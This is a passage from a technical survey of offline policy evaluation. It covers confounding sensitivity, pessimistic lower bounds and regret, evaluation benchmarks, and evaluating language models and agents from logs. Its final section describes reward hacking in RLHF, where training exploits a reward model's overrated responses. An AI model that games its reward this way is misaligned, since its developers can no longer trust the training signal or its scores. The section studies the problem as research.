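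A common response is sensitivity analysis, which asks how much the answer could change if hidden factors had a limited influence. In the marginal sensitivity model, a parameter $\Gamma$ limits how far hidden information can multiply or divide the odds that a patient receives a given dose. If $\Gamma=1$, the doctors relied on nothing outside the files. In this example, each patient's importance weight would normally be 2, but with hidden information the correct weight could be anything from $1+1/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma$. The lowest possible value of "always B" comes from giving the successes on B as little weight, and the failures as much, as these limits allow, while the weighted patients still add up to the whole population. With unlimited data, the ranges are:

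| $\Gamma$ | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.39 to 0.76 |

At $\Gamma=1.2$, B still seems better, and neither range contains the true value for its dose. From about $\Gamma=1.4$, the ranges overlap and the analyst can no longer rank the doses. The correct $\Gamma$ is 4, because the odds of receiving B were 4 to 1 for hardy patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, compared with even odds in the files. The analyst can't learn this from the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an estimate as trustworthy when the range is narrow, but that holds only if the analyst has chosen a large enough $\Gamma$.

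In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive formulas for a policy's worst-case value under this model and choose the policy with the highest one. For sequences of decisions, Rawat describes a method that limits the hidden influence at each step and subtracts its worst possible effect in every backup.

Hidden confounding also undermines smoothness bounds. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of two systems that produce exactly the same records, although a treatment level of zero is the best choice in one and the worst in the other. The paper adds a second smoothness assumption to address this. The first assumption limits how fast a given group's average outcome can change with the dose. The second limits how much groups that received different doses can differ in their average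 outcome under the same dose. Together, they give a range for the average outcome at any dose, including one that nobody received.

In simulations with hidden confounding, a version of Khan and colleagues' bounds adapted to doses contained the true value for only 4% to 14% of the doses tested. All the tested doses appeared in the data, so the bounds shrank to a single number, which was usually wrong. Zhang's ranges always contained the true value, and their average widths were 4% to 11% of the outcome scale. However, the analyst must supply both limits, and can use the data to show that they are too strict but not that they are loose enough.

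Randomizing the actions removes hidden confounding because nothing about the patient can influence the choice. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines a small randomized experiment with a large confounded log. In this design, which also requires a simulator, the experiment makes the comparison valid, and the log only reduces the remaining estimation error.

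## What does pessimism cost in accuracy, and when is it worth it?

Analysts use offline estimates to state what a policy is worth, to rank several policies and choose one, or to certify that a policy reaches some minimum before anyone uses it. A lower bound is designed for certification. It deliberately underestimates the policy's value, and whether it helps with ranking depends on the problem.

For "always A", the clinic's observed success rate of 0.60 equals the true value, but the 95% lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.47. An administrator who planned for 47 recoveries per 100 patients would expect 13 too few. Collecting the data again wouldn't fix this, because the lower bound is below the true value in nearly every dataset. The deduction shrinks with more records. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, it would be 0.01 for A but still 0.12 for C.

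### A valid bound can be useless

If rewards can't be negative, 0 is a valid lower bound on the value of every policy, whatever the data contain. But we can't use this bound to show that a policy performs well, and it ranks all policies equally.

A bound that uses the data can be almost as unhelpful. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, warn against "blind pessimism", which subtracts the same large constant from every estimate. Subtracting 0.70 from the clinic's observed rates gives −0.10 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.30 for C. None of these estimates exceeds its true value, but C still ranks first. The deduction can change the choice only if it is larger where there are fewer records.

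A test of a conservative estimator needs to measure both how often its lower bound exceeds the true value and how far below the true value the bound usually falls.

### Why a lower bound limits regret

Suppose the analyst has a number $L(\pi)$ for every candidate policy, and every one of them is at or below the true value $V(\pi)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $L$, and $\pi^*$ the policy that is truly best. Then

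$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the bounds are valid, and the next because $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound. Subtracting each side from $V(\pi^*)$ gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

The regret is no larger than the gap between the best policy's value and that policy's lower bound. All the bounds have to hold at once because the analyst can't know in advance which policy will rank highest. With the correction for three policies, the clinic's lower bound for A is 0.45, so the regret can't exceed 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

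*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives a regret bound for choosing the policy with the highest "estimate minus margin". If every estimate is within its margin of the truth in either direction, the regret is at most twice the best policy's margin. The factor is two because the best policy's estimate may already be too low by as much as its margin before the analyst subtracts that margin.

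The analyst can't report this guarantee as a number because it depends on the best policy's true value. The records don't rule out a success rate of 1 for C, so the analyst could promise only that A's success rate is at most 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 below that of the best policy.

### Data on one policy or on all of them

The limit on regret depends only on the data for the best policy. The other candidates can have very poor data, as long as their bounds are valid. Jiang and Xie call this requirement single-policy coverage, as opposed to all-policy coverage. The analyst doesn't have to know which policy is best.

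Choosing by point estimate requires much more. If $\hat\pi$ now has the highest estimate $\hat V$, its regret splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The three terms are the underestimate of the best policy, the best policy's estimate minus the chosen policy's, and the overestimate of the chosen policy. The second can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. In the clinic, the terms are 0, −0.40 and 0.70, which add up to a regret of 0.30. Any candidate could be chosen, and the winner's curse makes those with large errors more likely to be, so keeping the overestimate small takes good data on every candidate.

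Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records. Each of the other 999 succeeds 1% of the time and has a single record. About ten of those 999 records will be successes, and each gives its action a perfect observed rate. The first action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its observed rate will be lower. An analyst who picks the action with the highest observed rate will therefore almost always choose one that succeeds only 1% of the time. With Hoeffding's inequality and a correction for 1,000 actions, the lower bound is about 0.97 for the first action and below zero for all the others.

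Few real problems have 1,000 treatments with one patient each. Buckman and colleagues argue that problems involving sequences of decisions still resemble this example, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are over a million policies that always take the same action in the same state. They add that most policies in real tasks are bad and few have good data. If so, some bad policy will nearly always have a very high estimate. The argument is plausible and fits the overestimation that researchers have seen in practice, but it concerns typical problems and is not a theorem.

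Jin and colleagues study policies that make one decision per patient based on the patient's characteristics, when the logging probabilities are known. Their regret guarantee shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{C_*n}$, where $C_*$ is the smallest probability, across all types of patient, that the logging policy takes the best policy's action. An earlier guarantee for point estimates, by Kitagawa and Tetenov, uses the smallest logging probability of any action instead of $C_*$. In the clinic, $C_*$ is 0.90. The smallest probability of any action is 0.01 if dose D is excluded, which makes the earlier guarantee weaker by a factor of about 9.5. With D included, that probability is 0 and the earlier guarantee doesn't apply.

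Pessimism can achieve low regret even when the data cover the best policy poorly. If another policy is well covered and nearly as good, the regret is at most the difference in their values plus twice the well-covered policy's margin.

The constants in these results are large. For the clinic's four policies and 95% confidence, Jin and colleagues' theorem requires a margin of about 5.4 for "always A", on a scale from 0 to 1. The clinic would need more than 16,000 patients before the guarantee ruled out even the largest possible regret. In practice, Jin and colleagues set the size of the penalty by cross-validation, and report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets. The theorem explains why this method might work, but its guarantee doesn't cover a penalty chosen this way.

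### When the rarely tried dose is the best one

In the clinic, choosing C by its point estimate loses 0.30 in success rate, and choosing A by its lower bound loses nothing. This result depends on C's true success rate, which the analyst can't see. If that rate were 0.90 instead of 0.30, choosing A would lose 0.30 and choosing C would lose nothing.

| True rate of C | Best dose | Regret from choosing C | Regret from choosing A | Guaranteed limit for A |
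|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The last column is the best dose's true value minus A's lower bound of 0.45. The guarantee holds in both rows, but it is weak in the second, where the best dose has one record.

The records slightly favor the second row, because a single recovery on C is three times as likely at a success rate of 0.90 as at 0.30. The case for A has to rest on something else, such as a belief that doses the doctors rarely gave are usually worse.

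Over repeated datasets, choosing the highest importance-weighting estimate has an average regret of about 0.10 if C's true rate is 0.30. If the rate is 0.90, the average is about 0.14, because in many datasets no patient would recover on C. Choosing by lower bound would nearly always lead to A, for an average regret of about 0 if C's rate is 0.30 and about 0.30 if it is 0.90. Pessimism therefore has the lower expected regret if the analyst thinks the chance that C is the good dose is below about 38%, while at even odds the point estimate does.

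Analysts don't have to make either choice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises those with poor coverage to report an interval and delay deployment until they can collect more data. A trial of C on a few dozen patients would provide enough data to decide in either row.

### Optimism can match pessimism in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that pessimism is the best rule in general. They study problems like the clinic's, with one decision and no patient characteristics. An action $i$ with $n_i$ records and an observed average of $\hat r_i$ gets the score

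$$\hat r_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

and the analyst takes the action with the highest score. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in CQL.) A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero leaves the plain average. In the clinic's records, any $\alpha$ below about −0.45 leads to A and any higher value leads to C.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can keep its worst-case regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the least recorded action. They also prove that every rule of this form achieves that rate, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ is no larger in either direction than an ordinary confidence margin. A pessimistic rule does worst when the rarely recorded action is the best, and an optimistic rule does worst when that action is bad. In both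 cases, the regret depends on how far off the estimate for that action can be.

Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism achieves the best possible worst-case rate too. Their result is compatible with that of Xiao and colleagues because the two cover different sets of problems. Jin and colleagues consider problems where the logging policy takes the best action reasonably often, while Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records and let any action be the best, even one with a single record. Pessimism has an advantage only if the analyst can rule out, or is willing to neglect, problems where the best action has very few records.

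Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can adapt to every problem and do nearly as well as the best rule for that problem. For any rule, there is a problem in which its regret is many times that of another rule with a good worst case, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. But both regrets can be tiny. In the problems they use for the proof, one action is better by at least 0.5. With 100 or more records of each action, a plain comparison of averages picks the wrong one in fewer than one dataset in three million. The ratio is large because the other rule's regret is even closer to zero.

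The comparison also depends on which actions have plenty of data. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has plenty, and optimism does well if all the bad actions do, since any action that still looks promising is then likely to be good. The condition for optimism is harder to meet when there are many actions. Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random half of the actions have unlimited records and the others have one each. Pessimism then has a better regret guarantee than optimism at least half the time with two actions, and at least 99.6% of the time with ten. In their simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism had the lowest actual regret also approached 1 as the number of actions grew. Doctors don't choose treatments at random, and if they mostly choose good ones, their records favor pessimism even more.

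Xiao and colleagues find a criterion that favors pessimism. They divide each problem's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, which is the smallest typical error of a good estimator that already knows which action is best. The pessimistic rule keeps this ratio below a slowly growing limit in every problem, but the ratio can grow faster than that limit for the optimistic rule and the plain average.

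In the clinic example, the standard error can stand in for difficulty. When C's true rate is 0.30, the best dose is A, whose rate has a standard error of about 0.05, and the regret from choosing C is six times the difficulty. When C's rate is 0.90, C is the best dose, but it has only one record and a standard error of 0.30, so the regret from choosing A only equals the difficulty. Under the criterion, mistakes count for less when the best action has little data, and pessimism makes mistakes of this kind. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the criterion as a characterization of pessimism. It doesn't give an analyst who wants low regret in every problem a reason to be pessimistic.

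### Guaranteed return and worst-case regret

Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound maximizes the return the analyst can guarantee. An equally cautious analyst might prefer to minimize the largest possible regret, which can lead to a different policy. Suppose dose A had a success rate of exactly 0.45, and the records allowed any rate from 0.05 to 1 for dose C. A has the higher lower bound, but choosing A could forgo up to 0.55 in success rate, while choosing C could forgo at most 0.40. An analyst minimizing the largest regret would therefore choose C over A.

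| Policy | Guaranteed success rate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.45 | 0.55, if C's rate is 1 |
| Always C | 0.05 | 0.40, if C's rate is 0.05 |
| C for 58% of patients, A for the rest | 0.22 | 0.23 |

An analyst who wants the best guarantee picks A. One who wants to limit regret prefers C to A, and prefers the mixture to either because it limits the loss whichever dose turns out to be better. With A's actual rate of 0.60, "always A" has a smaller worst-case regret than "always C" (0.40 against 0.55), but a mixture that gives C to 42% of patients again does better, at 0.23. If mixtures are possible, the regret criterion selects A alone only when C can't be better. The guaranteed-return criterion instead favors tested treatments, as Higbee noted.

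Decision theory doesn't settle which aim is right. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must act as if they were maximizing a guaranteed return. The result applies only to people who accept those axioms.

The choice depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do. If doing worse than the existing treatment means more patients die, the guaranteed return is the natural aim. A website that can withdraw an unsuccessful advertisement after a day loses little by trying it, and may lose more over the years by never trying anything unfamiliar.

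### How researchers score estimators

Benchmarks score an estimator against policies whose true values are known from a simulator. The table illustrates the usual measures with the clinic's numbers. It compares the observed rates of A, B and C with their separate 95% lower bounds, counting C's negative bound as 0.

| Measure | Observed rates | Lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.29 | 0.22 |
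| Rank correlation with the true values | −1 | 1 |
| Regret of the top-ranked policy | 0.30 | 0 |

The lower bounds have the smaller error here only because the observed rate for C is so inaccurate. For A alone, the observed rate has an error of 0 and the lower bound has an error of 0.13.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, the benchmark that made these three measures standard. DOPE also evaluates shortlists using regret@k, which is the value of the best policy overall minus the value of the best policy among the estimator's top k. In the clinic, C and B are the top two by observed rate, so regret@2 is 0.10.

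DOPE consists of simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and a robotic hand, with 10 to 96 policies per task. Fu and colleagues ran each policy at least 1,000 times to measure its true value. In one group of tasks, the data came from agents in training and covered the situations well, and the evaluated policies were trained on the same data. The other group had more varied data sources, including random actions and human demonstrations, and its policies were trained separately. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, which gives an idea of how much coverage matters.

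Fu and colleagues tested eight estimators, and none came close to perfect on any measure. With good coverage, fitted Q evaluation and learned models of the environment clearly beat methods based on importance weights. With poor coverage, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error and regret, but importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. When another version of fitted Q evaluation failed, it severely overestimated poor policies, whereas a learned model that failed gave all policies similar values.

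These results show why an analyst might want a conservative estimator, but not how much accuracy it would lose, because none of the eight estimators was conservative. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021), another benchmark of the period, uses mean squared error, which doesn't show that loss either. It gives an overestimate and an equally large underestimate the same score.

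*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows how matching scores can mislead. It constructs two estimators with the same mean squared error (11.3), rank correlation (0.413) and regret (zero). One undervalues some nearly optimal policies. The other overvalues some poor policies, so its top three include poor ones. A company that tries the top three on real customers would do more harm using the second estimator.

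Their alternative borrows the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's extra return by its volatility:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\text{value of the best of the top }k-\text{value of the logging policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the true values of the top }k}.$$

Another example compares an estimator that always underestimates with one that ranks policies at random. Their scores are almost the same on conventional measures. On the new measure, the conservative estimator scores higher when the logging policy is poor, the two score equally when the logging policy is mediocre, and the random estimator scores higher when the logging policy is already very good. In the last case, few policies improve on the logging policy, and the random shortlist is more likely to contain one.

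Kiyohara and colleagues then compared five standard estimators on seven control tasks, with ten repetitions of each. The best estimator by the Sharpe ratio for the top five policies differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, by mean squared error in 42 and by regret in 59. Kiyohara and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the new measure. These differences show that the choice of measure matters, but not that the Sharpe ratio is the right choice. It uses standard deviation to measure risk, so unusually good results also increase the measured risk. Three policies with success rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 are "riskier" by this measure than three that all have a rate of 0.60, though none of them is worse.

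Later studies have mostly kept the older measures. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses DOPE's three measures and describes energy-based transition models, a type of learned environment model from 2024, as the most accurate method on that benchmark. But better scores on value estimation may not lead to better decisions. Aouali found that with very many actions, the main obstacle to learning a good policy is the difficulty of searching for one, and that simpler objectives that are easier to optimize beat sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

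### An experiment where pessimism made the choice worse

Pessimism can also fail when the deduction reflects something other than the risk of a bad choice. In *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection*, Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues (2026) report a case from November 2026 in which a pessimistic rule chose worse policies as the data grew.

Sayah Varg and colleagues simulated a problem with three decisions in a row, each between two actions. The logging policy has access to which of four hidden states the system is in, and takes that state's favored action 95% of the time. The analyst sees only an imperfect signal of the state, so the records are confounded. The evaluation method is meant to correct for this with a proxy, another recorded variable that depends on the hidden state. The researchers deliberately gave the proxy only two values, too few to distinguish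 four states.

Both rules choose among six candidate policies using the same fit of the method to each dataset. The plain rule picks the policy with the highest estimated value. The pessimistic rule considers a region of functions around the fitted one and picks the policy whose lowest value within that region is highest. The table gives the average regret over 20 simulated datasets, on a scale where a policy can earn up to 3.

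| Recorded sequences | Pessimistic rule | Plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.095 | 0.089 |
| 8,000 | 0.122 | 0.023 |
| 32,000 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 128,000 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the most data, the pessimistic rule picked the random-action policy in all 20 datasets, while the plain rule always picked the best of the six policies.

Sayah Varg and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that the inadequate proxy leaves some features of the fitted functions undetermined by the data. The region can stay wide in those directions however many records there are, and policies whose values depend on those features keep a large penalty. Some of this uncertainty may be irrelevant to the choice between policies. Suppose one policy is worth $2+u$ and another $u$, where $u$ could be anything from −10 to 10. The first policy is better by exactly 2 whatever $u$ is. A lower bound on the difference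 between the two values excludes this shared uncertainty, which separate bounds on each value would include.

The experiment doesn't contradict the regret guarantee, because the pessimistic scores were not valid lower bounds. Sayah Varg and colleagues left out a restriction that the original theory requires, set the size of the region by a rule of thumb, and used a search that may miss the true minimum. But even valid bounds can favor the worse policy. If one policy is worth 0.8 with a lower bound of 0.1, and another is worth 0.3 with a lower bound of 0.2, the rule picks the second and loses 0.5 in value, which is within the 0.7 that the guarantee allows.

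The result also depended heavily on which policies were available. Sayah Varg and colleagues added a seventh candidate, a clone that imitates the recorded actions, and repeated the comparison in five new simulated environments. They then swapped the rewards of the two actions in those environments, so that imitating the logging policy was no longer a good choice. The table shows the average regret with 128,000 sequences, relative to the best of the seven policies.

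| Setting | Pessimistic, six candidates | Pessimistic, with clone | Plain, with clone | Clone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.181 | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Five new environments | 0.261 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| The same five, rewards swapped | 0.137 | 0.269 | 0.166 | 0.431 |

In the new environments, adding the clone removed most of the pessimistic rule's regret, and the remaining difference between the two rules was within the noise. With the rewards swapped, adding the clone increased the pessimistic rule's regret in four of the five environments and left it unchanged in the other, though the average increase was within the noise. A pessimistic rule tends to favor the clone because the clone's actions have the most data. This preference helps only if the logging policy was good.

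The plain rule had a clear advantage in only one of the six environments, all of which came from the same random generator. Sayah Varg and colleagues also tried a single-decision version on 19,433 patients from a randomized trial of aspirin after stroke, with artificial confounding in the training half. Adding the clone changed the estimated 14-day survival rate by less than 0.03 percentage points, and every interval included zero.

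## Does the problem arise when language models are evaluated from logs?

Yes, the problem arises in an extreme form. Suppose a company has records of its chatbot's conversations and wants to know how users would rate a new model. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the language model is the policy, because it gives a probability to every possible response. The clinic had only four actions, while a model that writes 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{1000}$ possible responses. Unless the responses are very short, almost every response by a new model is unseen.

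### Weights for whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

If the new model makes each token in a 200-token response 5% more likely than the old model did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. One response of the first kind therefore counts as much as 500 million of the second, although the two models differ by only 5% at each token.

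Some training algorithms replace the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. A response whose ratios are all 1.05 then has a weight of 1.05 at any length, while its true weight is 2.7 at 20 tokens and 17,000 at 200. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a length-dependent bias.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The study evaluated four other configurations: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. It treated GPT-5's score for each response as the truth.

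The effective sample size was below 1% of the records for the last three configurations and 26% for the copy with a new seed. The copy should have reached 100%, because two identical models should give every response a weight of 1. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the shortfall to numerical differences in the probabilities they obtained from an outside provider.

They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample sizes to between 82% and 99%. The estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They attribute this to poor coverage, since for the three configurations that differed from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses looked typical of the configuration being evaluated. The smoothing probably contributed too. At an effective sample size of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.23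 around their average of 1. Weights this similar give nearly the plain average of the logged rewards, whichever model is being evaluated.

### Missing judgments

Unlike a new treatment policy, a new language model can usually be tried on old prompts without anyone acting on its answers. The analyst can therefore see the new model's actions, but not what people would think of them or what effect they would have in the real world.

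Many teams fill in the missing ratings with a judge model, a language model that scores responses. Averaging its scores is a form of the direct method, with the judge as the reward model, and has the same weakness. If the judge scores long answers too highly and the new model writes longer answers than the old one, the estimate will be too high. Logged user ratings are not a safe substitute when users choose their own model, because of hidden confounding, which Jin and Syrgkanis avoid by using a randomized experiment.

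Landesberg and Narayan's main method calibrates the judge:

1. Obtain reliable labels for a small share of the logging policy's responses, for example 5%.
2. Fit a curve that converts the judge's score, and optionally the length of the response, into an expected label.
3. Have the new model answer the prompts, convert the judge's scores and average them.
4. Label another 50 to 200 of the new model's responses and test whether the converted scores are right on average. If they aren't, recalibrate or decline to report a value.

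The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5. Calibrated scores, adjusted for length, ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average. With about 5,000 prompts and 5% of them labeled, they ordered 99% correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. The raw scores already ordered 91% correctly, so calibration improved the ranking only a little, but it mattered much more for the estimated values. The usual 95% intervals around the raw averages contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Bootstrap intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

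Those coverage figures exclude the unhelpful configuration. The calibration data came from a model configured to help, and the converted scores for the unhelpful answers were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The check in step 4 detected this. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

The lower end of this method's interval can serve as an approximate lower bound if the calibration holds for the new model. Passing the check is limited evidence that it does. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average error over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, so a judge that overrates the new model by 0.02 will usually pass. The experiment also used GPT-5 in place of human raters, so it shows that a cheap model can be calibrated to an expensive one, which may have biases of its own.

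*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives intervals for judges that rate each response good or bad. It uses a labeled sample to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and approves 65% of a new model's responses. The share that is actually good is then (0.65 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70.

Landesberg and Narayan compared their calibrated scores with a correction for error rates on 9,999 pairs of responses. Both methods gave intervals with about the right coverage, but the intervals from the calibrated scores were nine times narrower. The correction did better when the labeled sample had an unrepresentative share of good responses. When that share was 30% or 70% instead of the true 51%, the correction stayed nearly unbiased, while the calibrated scores were off by 0.14.

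### Matching responses by meaning

Step 4 requires labels for the new model's responses. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, try to do without them by reusing labels from an older model. Their estimate starts with the judge's average score $\hat g$ for the new model's $N$ responses $\tilde z_j$, then corrects it with the judge's errors on the old model's $n$ labeled responses $z_i$:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

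The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator, but its weights $w_i$ are based on the meaning of the prompts and responses rather than on the models' probabilities. A separate network represents the meaning of each prompt and response as a list of numbers. The method then chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the old responses, taken together, as close as possible in meaning to the new ones.

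Suppose the judge overrates computer code by 0.2 and scores everything else correctly. If 10% of the old responses and 60% of the new ones are code, an unweighted correction lowers the estimate by 0.02 when it should lower it by 0.12. Matching responses by meaning can give the right correction even if no two responses share a sentence.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from two public collections. They defined a model's value as the share of comparisons it won against a set of opponents. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions with a weighted combination of small judge models.

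| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Judge with unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Matching by meaning | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |

The improvement for Claude is uncertain because the new method's error had a standard deviation of 0.077 across repetitions. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge, had errors of 0.15 to 0.23 on the same three models when used without correction.

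The method gives only a point estimate. Xiang and colleagues prove that it converges to the true value if the old responses cover the meanings of the new ones and the judge's error changes smoothly with meaning. The second condition is Khan and colleagues' smoothness assumption, applied to the judge's errors instead of patients' outcomes. Convergence can be slow. If meanings vary along eight dimensions, halving one part of the error takes 256 times as many labels. And because the weights must add up to 1, the method always matches a new kind of response to old ones, however different they are, and an analyst would have to check the distances to notice.

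### Agents that act over several turns

Replaying prompts isn't enough to evaluate an agent that browses websites or runs programs, because each action changes what the agent sees next and may have irreversible effects. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the environment with a model learned from another agent's logs. The new agent chooses an action in text, then the learned model generates a numerical representation of the next observation and predicts the reward. The two alternate until the task ends. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

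The tests covered question answering, science experiments in a text-based world, simulated household tasks and online shopping. Importance weights for whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance averaged 0.82 for the learned model, 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation and −0.61 for importance weighting.

The test was easier than it sounds because five of the six comparisons ranked five versions of a single agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. An estimator could do well just by detecting that random actions are bad. With only five versions to rank, the correlations are also very uncertain, and one had a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.

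This method also gives a point estimate without a lower bound. Liu and colleagues don't bound the total error, and rank correlation can't show whether the predicted rewards are too high. They think the pessimistic penalties developed for learned models in robot control don't apply to observations in free-form text.

### A health coach with seven users

Importance weighting is more practical when the analyst evaluates a few choices about each reply instead of the text itself. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with a chatbot that gave advice based on wearable-device data. Seven students used it for 350 turns and rated 280 of them. Each action combined the tool the chatbot used (web search, running code, email or none) with the style of its reply (concise or detailed), giving eight possible actions.

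The system hadn't recorded the probabilities of these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from the logs. They clipped the importance weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns, about one turn in the whole dataset. They evaluated four policies on three measures: a task score that rewards successful tool calls and penalizes failed ones, user satisfaction, and a total that weights these components differently for users with high and low health literacy.

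| Policy | Task score | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

"Always use a tool" has the highest total, and its interval is the only one entirely above zero, though barely. It also has the lowest task score and nearly the lowest satisfaction, so its lead seems to depend on how the total weights the components. The intervals come from resampling the 23 sessions as if they were independent, but the sessions came from only seven people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

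The average also hides large differences between users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. But Ozolcer and Bae divided seven people into four groups, so this result may describe one or two students.

They acknowledge that the sample is small and demographically narrow, and that errors in the estimated probabilities can bias the results. They also treat each turn as a separate decision and make no claim about the value of a policy over a long conversation. Still, they consider the procedure stable enough to guide changes to the policy without new user trials. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from seven people's data. The results are better suited to choosing what to test next.

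### Reward-model overoptimization

Developers also use learned scorers to train language models, and overestimation does more damage there than in evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Training therefore pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates, just as Q-learning moved the clinic's policy toward dose D. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization or reward hacking.

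In the best-known measurements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton scored the trained model's responses with a second, reference reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between this score and the score from the reward model used in training measures how far training has exploited that model's quirks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with enough optimization the reference score can fall while the training score keeps rising.

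A milder version of the problem occurs without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Because of the winner's curse, its predicted reward is too high on average.

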